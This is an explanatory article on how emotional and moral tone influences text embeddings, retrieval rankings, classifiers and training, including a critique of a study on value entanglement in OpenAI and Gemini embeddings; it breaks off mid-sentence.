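# Moral and emotional tone in text embeddings: effects on retrieval, moderation classifiers and monitors

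## Text embeddings, similarity scores and evaluative language

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector, that a model computes to represent a passage of text. Search engines, chatbots that answer from a company's documents, spam filters and content moderation systems compare these vectors instead of the words, and treat passages whose vectors are close together as similar in meaning. Evaluative language expresses or invites a judgement, such as anger, gratitude or moral condemnation. It is often irrelevant to a system's task but may still affect the result.

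Suppose someone searches a collection of health documents for "metformin side effects first weeks". Metformin is a common diabetes medicine. Three documents contain the answer:

- Metformin often causes nausea in the first weeks of treatment.
- It is a disgrace that nobody warned me: metformin often causes nausea in the first weeks of treatment.
- I am so grateful to the nurse who told me that metformin often causes nausea in the first weeks of treatment.

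All three documents state the same fact, so their tone should not affect how they rank in a search for that fact. But a lower score for the angry second document would not prove that anger was the cause, because that document is also longer than the first and mentions a missing warning. Any added clause can change a vector. A fair comparison would include a longer but calm version ("The leaflet in the waiting room mentions that metformin often causes nausea...").

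### From a passage to a score

An embedding model splits a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network computes a vector for each token in its context, and the model then combines these into one vector for the whole passage, often by averaging them. This vector has the same number of entries however long the passage is. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, gives default lengths of 1,536 numbers for the smaller of the company's two current models and 3,072 for the larger. Nobody assigns a meaning to each number. If a passage angrily describes nausea after taking a drug, the same list of numbers represents the drug, the nausea, the timing and the anger.

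The usual score for how alike two texts are is cosine similarity, the dot product of their vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score runs from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point the same way. Google's *Embeddings* guide for its Gemini models recommends cosine because it depends on direction and ignores magnitude. OpenAI scales its vectors to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the dot product is already the cosine. For such vectors, the squared straight-line distance equals 2 − 2cos(a, b), so ranking by distance gives the same order as ranking by cosine.

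The formula is a sum with one term for each position in the vector. Whatever a text's topic contributes and whatever its tone contributes end up in a single total, and the total does not show which was which. An invented example with three numbers makes this easier to see. Let the first number stand for "metformin and nausea", the second for other medical matter and the third for anger. (Real embeddings have no such labelled positions.)

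- A calm query is (1, 0, 0). The neutral document is (0.90, 0.44, 0), and its cosine with the query is 0.90.
- The angry document is (0.90, 0.44, 0.50). Its medical content is identical, but the extra component makes the vector longer, and dividing by that length brings the cosine down to 0.80.
- If the query is angry too, say (1, 0, 0.50), the angry document scores 0.92 and the neutral one 0.80.

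So tone can lower a score or raise it, depending on the tone of the text on the other side of the comparison.

### What systems do with the vectors

A dense retriever is a search system that embeds the query and the documents separately and returns the k documents most similar to the query. It can compute the document vectors beforehand, so it embeds only the query when a user searches. For example, OpenAI's sample code searches Amazon food reviews by embedding the query "delicious beans", scoring each review against it and returning the top three. The results depend only on the order of the scores, so if tone lowered every document's score by the same amount, the user would get the same list.

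A text can also be similar to a query without being a good answer to it. Google Cloud's *Choose an embeddings task type* warns that a question and its answer are not semantically similar, which can make search results worse. Google therefore lets developers specify what task an embedding is for, and optimises the vectors for that task.

Other systems treat two tickets as duplicates, or flag a message as resembling a known scam, when the cosine passes a fixed threshold. The size of the score then matters as well as the order, and a shift that would be harmless in a ranked list can push a text past the threshold. Thresholds also do not transfer well between models. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared model scores with human similarity ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2, most of the models gave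 cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, while E5 models gave 0.6 to 1, so a threshold of 0.7 would correspond to quite different degrees of similarity in these models.

A small trained classifier can also take the vector as input, without any comparison between texts. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. OpenAI gives an example that instead uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Trained on 80% of a sample of 1,000 food reviews, it predicted the star ratings of the rest with an average error of 0.39 stars. A classifier that sorted the reviews by star rating, from one to five, did much better on one-star and five-star reviews than on those in between. OpenAI suggests this is probably because their sentiment is more extreme.

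Cosine similarity weights every dimension of an embedding equally, but a classifier learns its own weights, so tone can affect the two differently. A classifier can give a large weight to a pattern that barely affects the cosine, or almost none to a pattern that affects it considerably. Two texts may therefore be near neighbours in a search index and still fall on opposite sides of a classifier's boundary. The effect of tone measured in one use may not hold in the other.

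### Retrieval-augmented generation and reranking

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a generative model answers from documents that a retriever has fetched. The retriever is very often dense. In the metformin case, a RAG chatbot would embed the patient's question, fetch perhaps five passages, and pass them to the generative model along with the question. If the useful passage ranked sixth, the generative model would not receive it.

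Many systems add a reranker between the two steps. This slower model takes the query and one document together and scores the document's relevance, and the system reorders the retriever's results by these scores. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026), which describes a family of open-weight retrieval models, reports that reranking made retrieval more accurate and reduced the number of tokens an AI agent used. A reranker might undo an effect of tone on the order of the documents it receives, but it cannot restore a document that the retriever left out.

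### Embedding models on offer in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large*, the product entry for that model, it was still the company's most capable embedding model in November 2026, although OpenAI's guide puts the end of its knowledge at September 2021. Google listed gemini-embedding-2 as its latest in July 2026 and kept the older gemini-embedding-001 available for text. The autumn brought several newcomers:

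- Embed 5, in a Pro and a Fast tier, which Cohere's *Embed 5* announced in September;
- EmbeddingGemma 2, a small open model from Google, which Dua and Schechter Vera (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, introduced in October;
- Microsoft Embedding 1, which Modi (2026), in *Simplify AI retrieval with embedding generation using Microsoft-Embedding-1*, presented in November.

Most of the new models also embed images, and their makers advertise them largely for finding answers in charts, tables and scanned pages. Their text embeddings are not necessarily new. Nemotron 3.5 Embed, for example, uses the same text embeddings as its predecessor so that customers can keep their existing indexes. Any effect of tone on those embeddings would carry over to the new model.

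### Valence, moral value and stance

"Tone" covers several properties that are easy to confuse. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a text's content or wording is. Moral value is how right or wrong people consider the conduct in a text. Stance is whether a text supports or opposes a particular claim. Each pair below is meant to differ in only one of these properties.

| What differs | One version | The other version |
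|---|---|---|
| Valence | To my delight, the parcel came on Tuesday. | To my dismay, the parcel came on Tuesday. |
| Moral value | She happily ate the cake she had bought. | She happily ate the cake she had stolen. |
| Stance | The council should close the bridge to cars. | The council should keep the bridge open to cars. |

The parcel sentences report one event in two moods, and nobody in them does anything right or wrong. The bridge sentences keep a level tone and change only the position on closing the bridge. The cake sentences separate tone from morality less cleanly, because the scene is equally cheerful in both but "stolen" is an unpleasant word as well as a moral one. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) point out in *Value Entanglement* that moral wrongs are also negatively valenced, so an experiment that varies the morality of its sentences will usually vary their pleasantness too unless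 it controls for that.

Valence and stance often differ in ordinary writing. "It is a disgrace that the bridge is still open to cars" is an angry sentence in favour of closing the bridge. A system that treated anger as opposition would wrongly classify it as opposing the closure.

Cho and colleagues note that people understand a good deed, a good meal and a good sentence to be good in different ways. They call a model's failure to keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart "value entanglement", and they report it in embedding models from OpenAI and Google as well as in generative models.

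### Two opposite errors

Evaluative contamination occurs when valence or moral value changes an embedding-based score in a task where neither is relevant. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. The metformin search would be an example if the angry document ranked lower because of its tone.

Polarity insensitivity is the opposite failure, in which the score barely changes when negation or a change of stance reverses what a text says. In one example from Cao, people had rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent, at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine embedding models scored the first sentence as closer to its own negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. One of the eight gave 0.94 to the negation and 0.82 to the paraphrase.

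The pattern held across a much larger set of sentence pairs, with negated versions produced by a software tool. When people had judged the two original sentences very dissimilar, the models placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner in 99.27% of cases on average. This is unsurprising, since a negated sentence keeps the topic and nearly all the words. But the negation was closer in 51.57% of cases even when people had rated the pair between 0.6 and 0.8, which means roughly equivalent in meaning. The partner was usually closer only for pairs rated above 0.8, in 77.25% of cases.

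These results directly measure how embeddings handle negation. They are not evidence about anger or moral content, and they do not show how often a working search system returns documents that contradict what the user asked for.

One model can make both errors. It might place two texts far apart because they state the same fact in different moods, and place two others close together because they make contrary claims in the same calm prose. Asking whether a model is "too sensitive" or "not sensitive enough" overall therefore does not help much. An adjustment that gives more weight to both sentiment and negation could reduce polarity insensitivity but make contamination worse.

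### Why the task decides

Whether an embedding's sensitivity to tone is an error depends on the task. A patient searching a collection for information about nausea needs the relevant facts regardless of a document's tone. A hospital manager searching the same collection for complaints about poor warnings wants angry documents first, so a retriever that ignored anger would serve the manager badly. Abuse detection also has to take hostility into account.

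Suppliers expect customers to use embeddings to analyze tone. Elastic's *jina embeddings v5 text* lists sentiment analysis among the uses of embeddings, along with spam filtering and finding duplicates. LanceDB's *Gemini*, documentation for a vector database, says that two texts with similar "subject matter or sentiment" should have similar embeddings. By that description, the similarity score is meant to reflect tone as well as subject matter.

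When OpenAI sorted food reviews into four clusters using only their embedding vectors, one cluster was about dog food, one consisted of negative reviews and two consisted of positive reviews. The method had grouped some reviews by subject and others by opinion. This was a demonstration, not a controlled test, and negative reviews differ from positive ones in subject as well as mood, because unhappy customers write about broken packaging and stale peanuts. Still, the result suggests that someone who clusters documents to find topics may get groups that share a mood instead.

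The same rule applies to polarity. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", a pair that Cao discusses, are both good results for a search about the horse's colour, but they are not interchangeable as answers. Google offers a setting for fact verification that aims to retrieve evidence supporting or refuting a statement, so a retriever should return both kinds. Ignoring stance is useful for that retrieval, but a developer who took a high similarity score as a sign that a document supports the statement would get false confirmations.

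Developers using gemini-embedding-2 name the task, such as "fact checking" or "classification", in a short prefix to the text. The prefix specifies which relationship between texts the similarity score should reflect, but tone may still affect the score.

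## How training puts moral and emotional tone into an embedding

Developers usually build an embedding model in stages. They start with a language model trained to predict words in a large body of text, then train it on pairs of texts whose vectors should be close together. The first pairs come from a very large, noisy collection, and later pairs come from smaller datasets chosen for particular tasks. Each stage can strengthen or weaken tone in the vectors, even if developers don't intend it.

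### Learning from word contexts

Word2Vec, an early method for computing word vectors, trained a small neural network to predict a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. Words that occur in similar contexts ended up with similar vectors. Antonyms share many contexts. For example, "delicious" and "disgusting" both follow "the soup was" and both appear near "menu", "waiter" and "taste", so their vectors lie close together despite their opposite meanings.

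The contexts still differ a little. "Delicious" probably occurs more often near "enjoyed", and "disgusting" near "complained". If a similar difference recurs for many other pairs of pleasant and unpleasant words, it forms a consistent direction in the vector space. In an invented example, each word has two numbers, one for food and one for pleasantness. "Delicious" is (0.95, 0.31) and "disgusting" is (0.95, −0.31). Their cosine is high, about 0.81, but the sign of the second number is enough to separate them. A classifier can therefore easily detect a difference in tone that has little effect on a similarity score.

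### Pleasantness and a "moral direction" in older embeddings

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan measured pleasantness in word vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The test scores each word by its average cosine similarity to a list of pleasant words minus its average cosine similarity to a list of unpleasant ones. Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, and the test also detected social stereotypes. In 2022 Wolfe and Caliskan extended the idea to the word vectors inside language models such as GPT-2 with the Valence-Assessing Semantics Test (VAST), and compared the results with human ratings of pleasantness.

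Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, applied a similar subtraction to sentences. They embedded a question such as "Should I kill people?" together with a yes answer and a no answer, and computed:

score = cos(yes answer, question) − cos(no answer, question)

The researchers averaged this over ten question templates. They computed the sentence vectors with SBERT, a version of the language model BERT adapted so that cosine similarity works for whole sentences. The verbs' moral scores correlated with their WEAT scores at r = 0.88, and at r = 0.73 with an older sentence encoder. The verbs came from the most positive and most negative ends of a list, and leaving out the middle tends to raise a correlation. Even so, a moral score that follows pleasantness this closely may largely measure pleasantness.

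Two years later the same group (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) looked for an attribute direction, a direction in vector space that tracks one property. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, they put positive, neutral and negative verbs into question templates, embedded the questions with SBERT and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The top component explained 25.64% of the variance, and they called it the "moral direction". The moral score of any phrase is the dot product of its vector with that direction.

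To check the scores, they asked people 117 yes-or-no questions about whether one should do something. The scores correlated at r = 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and at r = 0.79 with those of 234 crowd workers. The direction also picked the more acceptable of two statements in 84.16% of 966 test pairs, with no training on that dataset. Individual scores could still be far from human opinion:

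| Action | Score from the embedding | Students | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

"Killing time" shows that the score depends on the whole phrase, not only the verb. But the results still depended heavily on the choice of verbs. With randomly chosen verbs, the top component explained 14.73% of the variance on average, and its correlation with human answers was moderate at best. The researchers had chosen their verbs using earlier work that ranked them by their association with positive and negative words, which built pleasantness into the direction. The questions also differed little except in the action. In ordinary documents, subject matter would account for much more of the variation.

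These BERT-era findings show that a simple projection could recover evaluative information from sentence vectors, but not that this information changed search results.

### Contrastive training

A language model that has only learned to predict words gives poor embeddings. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini scored 30.55 on a multilingual benchmark before any embedding training, while the finished embedding model scored 68.32. The training in between is contrastive, which means it pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) describes the usual sequence as pretraining on loosely matched pairs and then fine-tuning on human-labelled data, with both stages minimising a number, or loss, called InfoNCE.

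Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, give a current version. For one query q it is:

L = −log [ e^(s(q, p⁺)/τ) / ( e^(s(q, p⁺)/τ) + e^(s(q, p⁻)/τ) + Σⱼ e^(s(q, pⱼ)/τ) ) ]

Here s is cosine similarity and p⁺ is the positive, a text that matches the query. The hard negative p⁻ is a text on the right topic that is a wrong answer. The in-batch negatives pⱼ are the positives of the other queries in the training batch. The temperature τ is a small number that controls how much a difference in similarity counts.

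Suppose the positive scores 0.8, the hard negative 0.7 and a single in-batch negative 0.2, with a temperature of 0.1. Dividing each score by the temperature and exponentiating gives about 2,981, 1,097 and 7. The positive's share of the total is 73%, which makes the loss 0.32. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its share, so it pushes the hard negative about 150 times as strongly as the in-batch one. The loss therefore mainly rewards whatever distinguishes the positive from the negatives that score closest to it.

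Whether that includes tone depends on the examples. The cases below are invented:

| Query | Positive | Negatives | Effect on tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm question about metformin | Angry post that answers it | Calm documents on related drugs | Rewards discarding it, because anger separates the positive from the query |
| Angry headline | The angry article under it | Articles on other subjects | Weakly rewards keeping it, because the subject already identifies the match |
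| Angry review of a kettle | Another angry review of that kettle | Happy review of that kettle | Strongly rewards keeping it, because nothing else separates the two reviews |
| Calm question about metformin | Calm answer | Equally calm document that does not answer | Little direct effect |

Web data probably resembles the headline case. In the first stage, Lee and colleagues trained on pairs of titles and passages from a billion-scale web corpus, without hard negatives. A title and its passage often share a mood as well as a subject, so a little information about tone would help match them. This follows from the form of the loss, but they did not measure it.

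*MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish language model trained on examples similar to the kettle case. Its developers generated 40,737 triples with a large language model, and no human checked them. Each triple contains an original text, a positive that expresses the same sentiment in different words, and a negative that changes the sentiment but keeps the topic, subject, context and length, altering as few words as possible. Training on such triples teaches the model to give texts different embeddings even when they differ only in tone.

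The same training phase made the Turkish model worse at clustering and at matching translations. The developers compensated by averaging in weights from the earlier phase, which raised the clustering score from 62.19 to 66.46. The later phase also included other data, so it is unclear from these figures whether stronger sentiment interfered with grouping by topic.

Other training choices affect how much such examples influence the embedding. Lee and colleagues limit each fine-tuning batch to one dataset, because distinguishing a positive from other targets of the same task is more informative than distinguishing it from targets of another task, such as classification labels. In a batch of only sentiment data, nearly every useful contrast is one of tone. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) reports a recipe that drops in-batch negatives after the first stage and compares texts only within explicit groups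 of eight candidates. What the model learns about tone then depends on which texts the developers put in those groups.

Hard negatives can also reduce the influence of tone on an embedding. To find theirs, Lee and colleagues trained a first model without hard negatives, used it to retrieve each query's nearest neighbours, and had Gemini score those neighbours for relevance. The lowest-scoring neighbours made the best hard negatives. If the first model tends to place texts with the same mood together, many of these neighbours will share the query's tone without answering the query. Training a model to push them away from the query would then make tone matter less. None of the published results isolates this effect, so its size is unknown.

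### Sentiment and toxicity tasks

Developers compare general-purpose embedding models mainly on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) and its multilingual extension. The benchmark covers classification, clustering and similarity as well as retrieval. For each classification task, the evaluator samples 8 to 16 texts per label, embeds them and trains a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the vectors (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025, *MMTEB*). The score is how well the classifier performs on the remaining test texts.

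A classifier with so few examples cannot find a faint pattern among thousands of numbers, so it does well only if the property stands out in the vectors. For several tasks, that property is tone. The task list in *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) includes the sentiment of IMDB film reviews and of tweets. Lee and colleagues also report scores for Amazon reviews and a dataset of emotions. A model whose vectors discarded tone completely would therefore lose points, even if this made it better at finding facts.

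Similar tasks also appear in the training data. *Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2025) lists the public data used to train BGE-en-ICL, an open embedding model. The list includes IMDB reviews, Amazon reviews, tweet sentiment, emotions and ToxicConversations, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. MTEB has tasks with the same names.

Leaving out the benchmark's own training sets does not necessarily remove sentiment from training. Lee and colleagues excluded many of them, but had Gemini write new classification data, including sentiment and review datasets. They compared the model's accuracy with and without this synthetic data:

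| Benchmark task | Without synthetic data | With synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 67.29 | 96.51 |
| Amazon reviews, star rating | 48.84 | 57.00 |
| Emotion | 48.70 | 55.90 |

Guessing would score about 50% on the positive-or-negative task. Before the extra training, a small classifier could only partly tell from the embedding whether a reviewer was pleased; afterwards, it was almost always right. This is the most direct evidence here that a training choice makes tone easier to read from a modern embedding, but it does not show how much the cosine similarity between two texts changed.

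The way developers turn labels into contrastive examples affects how much an embedding reflects topic. *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025) describes a format in which the text is the query, its correct label is the positive and other labels are the hard negatives. Training then moves every unfavourable review towards the vector for the same label, whatever product it is about. *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026), which describes an e-commerce model, pairs a document with another from the same class and uses a document from a different class as the negative. If the classes are complaints and praise, a complaint about a kettle and one about a novel can be a positive pair, so the loss is lower when their embeddings reflect tone rather than subject.

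Gemini's task prefixes may limit the side effects. During training, the developers attach a prefix to the query but not to the target text, so the model could in principle emphasize sentiment for one prefix and suppress it for another. But all tasks share the same network, and Shanbhogue and colleagues randomly omit the prefix so that the model also works without it. The model therefore trains on some classification examples without a prefix to identify the task.

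Developers also have a commercial reason to train on a broad mix of tasks. When Lee and colleagues trained a model only on multilingual retrieval data, it scored 58.24 on the multilingual benchmark. A model trained on varied tasks in English alone scored 66.75. The gap between the scores reflects many tasks unrelated to sentiment, but it gives developers competing for a high average a reason not to train only on retrieval.

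### Accidental patterns in relevance labels

Training can also teach a model an unintended preference. In retrieval datasets, the documents labeled relevant to a query may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to the query. Three 2026 papers examine this for fluency, the source of a text and the type of document. None tests emotional or moral tone, so applying their findings to tone is an inference.

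For *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) took 1,000 matched queries and documents, plus about 200,000 unlabelled documents on similar topics. They put the string "[X]" in front of 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the others. After fine-tuning on this data, two small models had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the string, although relevant documents in the test were equally common with and without it. Models trained with the string split evenly showed no such effect, and neither did BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by matching words. The experiment shows that training can give documents with an irrelevant mark a general advantage in search.

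Valentini and colleagues then looked for the same thing in three widely used retrievers: BGE-en-ICL, NV-Embed-v2 and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. Given only a document's vector and no query, a linear classifier estimated how likely the document was to have been labelled relevant. It beat chance on most datasets, but barely on two scientific and medical ones. The retrievers generally found the right document more easily when it had a high estimate. This gap persisted when the researchers compared Wikipedia paragraphs matched for other features, and it was much smaller for BM25. The evidence for these real retrievers is correlational, and the researchers do not claim to have shown a cause.

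The favoured documents tended to be broad and self-contained. Among answers from the Stack Exchange forums, theoretical explanations had higher estimates than step-by-step guides. Among web pages in MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages, the favoured ones were clean and objective, while the disfavoured ones were disjointed, badly formatted or commercial. Of these findings, the preference for "objective" pages is the closest to a preference about tone. A language model wrote these descriptions, and a second model using the MS MARCO description correctly sorted only 69.2% of unseen pages.

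In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied source bias, the tendency to rank a passage written by a large language model above a human passage with the same meaning. Their measure runs from −1, when machine-written passages fill all top five places, to 1, when human ones do. Retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on nearly every dataset, while results for the other models were mixed. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO lowered the score of a retriever called Contriever from 0.280 to 0.012 on that collection.

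The proposed reason is that relevant passages in MS MARCO resemble machine-written ones. Both are more predictable to a language model, a rough sign of fluency, and both use slightly rarer words. Huang and colleagues tested this by changing only the negatives:

| Negatives used in training | Average preference (negative = machine text) |
|---|---|
| In-batch only | −0.023 |
| In-batch plus one hard negative | −0.097 |
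| Hard negative only | −0.109 |

In-batch negatives are passages labelled relevant to another query, so they share whatever features labelled passages have, while hard negatives come from the whole collection and don't share those features. The result fits the explanation, but hard negatives also change the difficulty of training, and the model trained with in-batch negatives retrieved less accurately.

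Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also attribute the bias to training but dispute the role of fluency. They report the difference between the retrieval scores for human and machine text as a percentage of their average. On the scientific dataset SciFact, Contriever went from 19.9% in favour of human text to 25.5% in favour of machine text after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. Fine-tuning on NQ320K, a set of Google queries and Wikipedia passages, gave 96.4% in favour of human text on that dataset. Fine-tuning on a machine-rewritten version of the same passages gave 49.7% in favour of machine text. The direction of the preference therefore depends on the training collection.

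They then tested whether a retriever gives its higher score to the passage that is more predictable to its own encoder. Agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance, and for Contriever on SciFact it was 42.2%. Huang and colleagues measured predictability with a separate language model and did find a link to retrieval scores, but the correlations were only −0.021 to −0.033. Fluency alone is therefore a weak explanation, and it remains uncertain which features retrievers respond to.

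The mechanism does not require the feature to be fluency. Huang and colleagues show that contrastive training pushes the score towards a sum:

score(q, d) ≈ score from meaning + score from other features

The second part appears whenever those features help predict which documents are positives. Suppose that 80% of the positives are calm and 20% angry, that 60% of the negatives are calm and 40% angry, and that tone is unrelated to meaning. The loss is lowest when the model adds log(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 to a calm document's score and log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 to an angry one's. The score is cosine similarity divided by temperature, so at a temperature of 0.05 the gap of 0.98 becomes a difference of about 0.05 in cosine similarity, in favour of the calm document for every query. If calm documents were equally common among positives and negatives, both terms would be zero.

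## The direct test on two commercial embedding models

Training can lead embedding models to record moral and emotional tone for several reasons, but this does harm only if it affects a score that should not depend on tone. Cho and colleagues tested for this effect in two commercial products, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and an embedding model from Google's Gemini family. They asked whether the morality of an action changes embedding-based estimates of how grammatical the sentence describing it is or of the price of an object in the scene.

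The study was mainly about generative models. Outsiders cannot examine the internal activity of closed models such as GPT and Gemini, so the researchers used embeddings from the same companies as the closest substitute. The embedding test is therefore a small part of the study, with fewer checks than the rest.

### Sentences in which morality and grammar vary separately

The MoralGrammar68 set contains four versions of each of 17 sentences, for a total of 68. Each sentence describes one action in the first person. Seven actions are good, such as sheltering refugees, seven are bad, such as spreading rumours about a neighbour, and three are neutral, such as taking the lift instead of the stairs. The first version of each sentence has no errors, the second has one, the third has two or three, and the fourth has four or more.

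One group of native English speakers rated the sentences for morality and another group rated them for grammaticality, both on a scale from −10 to 10. These are the average ratings for four of the sentences:

| Sentence | Grammaticality | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | −7.00 | 8.66 |
| I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. | 8.21 | −8.14 |
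| I sells fake cancers medications for desperate patients. | −7.45 | −9.20 |

Across the whole set, people's ratings of grammaticality and morality correlated at only 0.05. People readily gave high grammar ratings to sentences about terrible things. A good automatic measure of grammaticality should therefore be almost unrelated to morality in these sentences.

A second set, MoralEconomic68, uses the same 17 actions but adds an irrelevant object at four price levels. In one group of sentences, the kidney donor notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio, a $450 Seiko, a $7,500 Omega or a $39,500 Patek Philippe. Every action appears at all four price levels, so price and morality are also nearly unrelated (r = 0.05).

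### Semantic projection

Cho and colleagues used semantic projection, a method other researchers had developed for word vectors, to get a grammar score from an embedding. To order animals by size, for example, someone can subtract the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" to get an attribute direction for size, then measure how closely each animal's vector points along it. "Elephant" should score higher than "mouse".

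Cho and colleagues built their directions from short phrases:

| Direction | Positive phrases | Negative phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | morally virtuous, ethical, high moral value, very conscientious, morally upstanding, ethically scrupulous | morally wrong, unethical, low moral value, truly nefarious, without honor, ethically depraved |
| Grammatical | syntactically accurate, grammatical, well written, linguistically correct, syntactically well-formed | syntactically inaccurate, ungrammatical, poorly written, linguistically incorrect, syntactically ill-formed |
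| Economic | expensive, financially costly, monetarily costly, high economic value | cheap, financially inexpensive, monetarily affordable, low economic value |

If e(x) is the embedding of a text x, the direction d and the score of a sentence s are:

d = average of e(positive phrases) − average of e(negative phrases)

score(s) = cos(e(s), d)

A sentence's moral score is the cosine of its vector with the moral direction, and its grammatical score is the cosine with the grammatical direction. The researchers calculated both scores for "I stole medication from an elderly patient in my care," for the version that begins "I stealed medication," and for the two versions with more errors. If both directions work, the grammatical score should fall as the errors accumulate, while the moral score should stay low.

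An invented example with four numbers shows how this can go wrong. The first number represents praise or blame of any kind, the second something specifically moral, the third something specifically grammatical, and the fourth the rest of the content. The moral direction is (0.76, 0.65, 0, 0) and the grammatical direction is (0.76, 0, 0.65, 0).

| Sentence | Vector | Moral score | Grammatical score |
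|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of medication, no errors | (−0.3, −0.3, 0.1, 0.9) | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| Kidney donation, many errors | (0.3, 0.3, −0.1, 0.9) | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The garbled sentence scores higher for grammar because both directions contain a large share of general praise and blame, which outweighs the small grammatical part.

### Results for OpenAI and Gemini

OpenAI's model showed a similar effect. Its moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.58, about as much as the two directions in the example. Its moral and grammatical scores for the 68 sentences correlated at 0.80, while the human ratings correlated at 0.05.

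The next table lists how the scores from each direction correlated with human ratings on MoralGrammar68 and with the logarithm of the object's price on MoralEconomic68:

| Model and direction | Human moral ratings | Human grammaticality ratings | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, moral | 0.82 | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| OpenAI, grammatical | 0.68 | 0.14 | – |
| OpenAI, economic | – | – | 0.27 |
| Gemini, moral | 0.53 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
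| Gemini, grammatical | 0.59 | −0.09 | – |
| Gemini, economic | – | – | −0.13 |

Scores on OpenAI's moral direction closely follow people's moral ratings and are unaffected by grammar. Scores on its grammatical direction also follow moral ratings and barely reflect grammar. Based on squared correlations, human moral ratings account for about 46% of the variation in the grammatical scores, while human grammaticality ratings account for about 2%. An analysis of variance, which compares average scores between groups of sentences, confirmed that the morality of the action predicted the grammatical score.

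Cho and colleagues describe the Gemini results as highly similar to OpenAI's, but this holds only for the grammatical direction. Gemini's moral direction was much less accurate than OpenAI's and also picked up some grammar. Gemini's grammatical direction tracked human moral ratings slightly better than its moral direction did, and the moral direction tracked grammar better than the grammatical direction did.

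The two models differed most on price. In OpenAI's model, moral and economic scores were almost unrelated. The correlation is given as −0.06 in the paper's text and −0.19 in its table, both weak for 68 sentences. In the Gemini model, the correlation was 0.62, although the economic direction did not follow actual prices at all. A cheap watch in a story about a kidney donation would therefore tend to score as more expensive than a luxury clock in a story about someone selling fake medicine.

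### Whether the grammatical direction measures grammar

The correlation of 0.14 makes these results hard to interpret. The researchers conclude that the models represent grammaticality and that moral value distorts it. But a score that hardly follows grammaticality may not be measuring it. If it isn't, the score's response to moral value is no evidence that the models mix the two.

The choice of phrases could easily cause such a failure. "Well written" and "correct" are praise, and "poorly written" and "ill-formed" are blame, so subtracting one group from the other gives a direction that is partly about grammar and partly about good and bad in general. The moral phrases have the same structure, and "very conscientious" could also describe a careful writer. In the invented example, a direction of (0, 0, 1, 0) would have scored the theft sentence 0.1 and the donation sentence −0.1, which is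 the right order, so the sentence vectors did contain the information about grammar that the direction failed to pick out.

Such overlap is common among directions built from opposites. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) built 28 such directions from word pairs such as kind and cruel, and projected 301 words onto each. They used the vectors that generative models, mainly from Google's Gemma 3 family, store for individual words. Three underlying dimensions captured 40 to 55% of the variation. These resembled the three that psychologists have found in people's ratings of words since the 1950s: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive.

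An overlap between two evaluative directions may therefore reflect how people use words rather than a fault in the model. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a correction that removes much of the overlap, the average correlation between the models' scores and human ratings fell by about 20%. But they studied single words inside generative models, and sentence embeddings may behave differently.

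The phrases may also match sentences about grammatical errors and miss sentences that contain them. "The teacher called my essay ungrammatical" is grammatical, but its embedding should be close to that of "ungrammatical" because both are about grammar. "I buyed a new phone" contains an error but is about shopping. Ignoring such errors is useful in an embedding model for search, since a user who types "buyed" wants the same documents as one who types "bought".

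Part of the correlation of 0.80 would arise from the overlapping directions alone. If sentence vectors varied equally in every direction, scores on two directions with a cosine of 0.58 would correlate at 0.58, whatever the sentences described. Real vectors vary unevenly, but the published figures allow a rough check. Holding human moral ratings constant, the remaining correlation between the moral and grammatical scores is:

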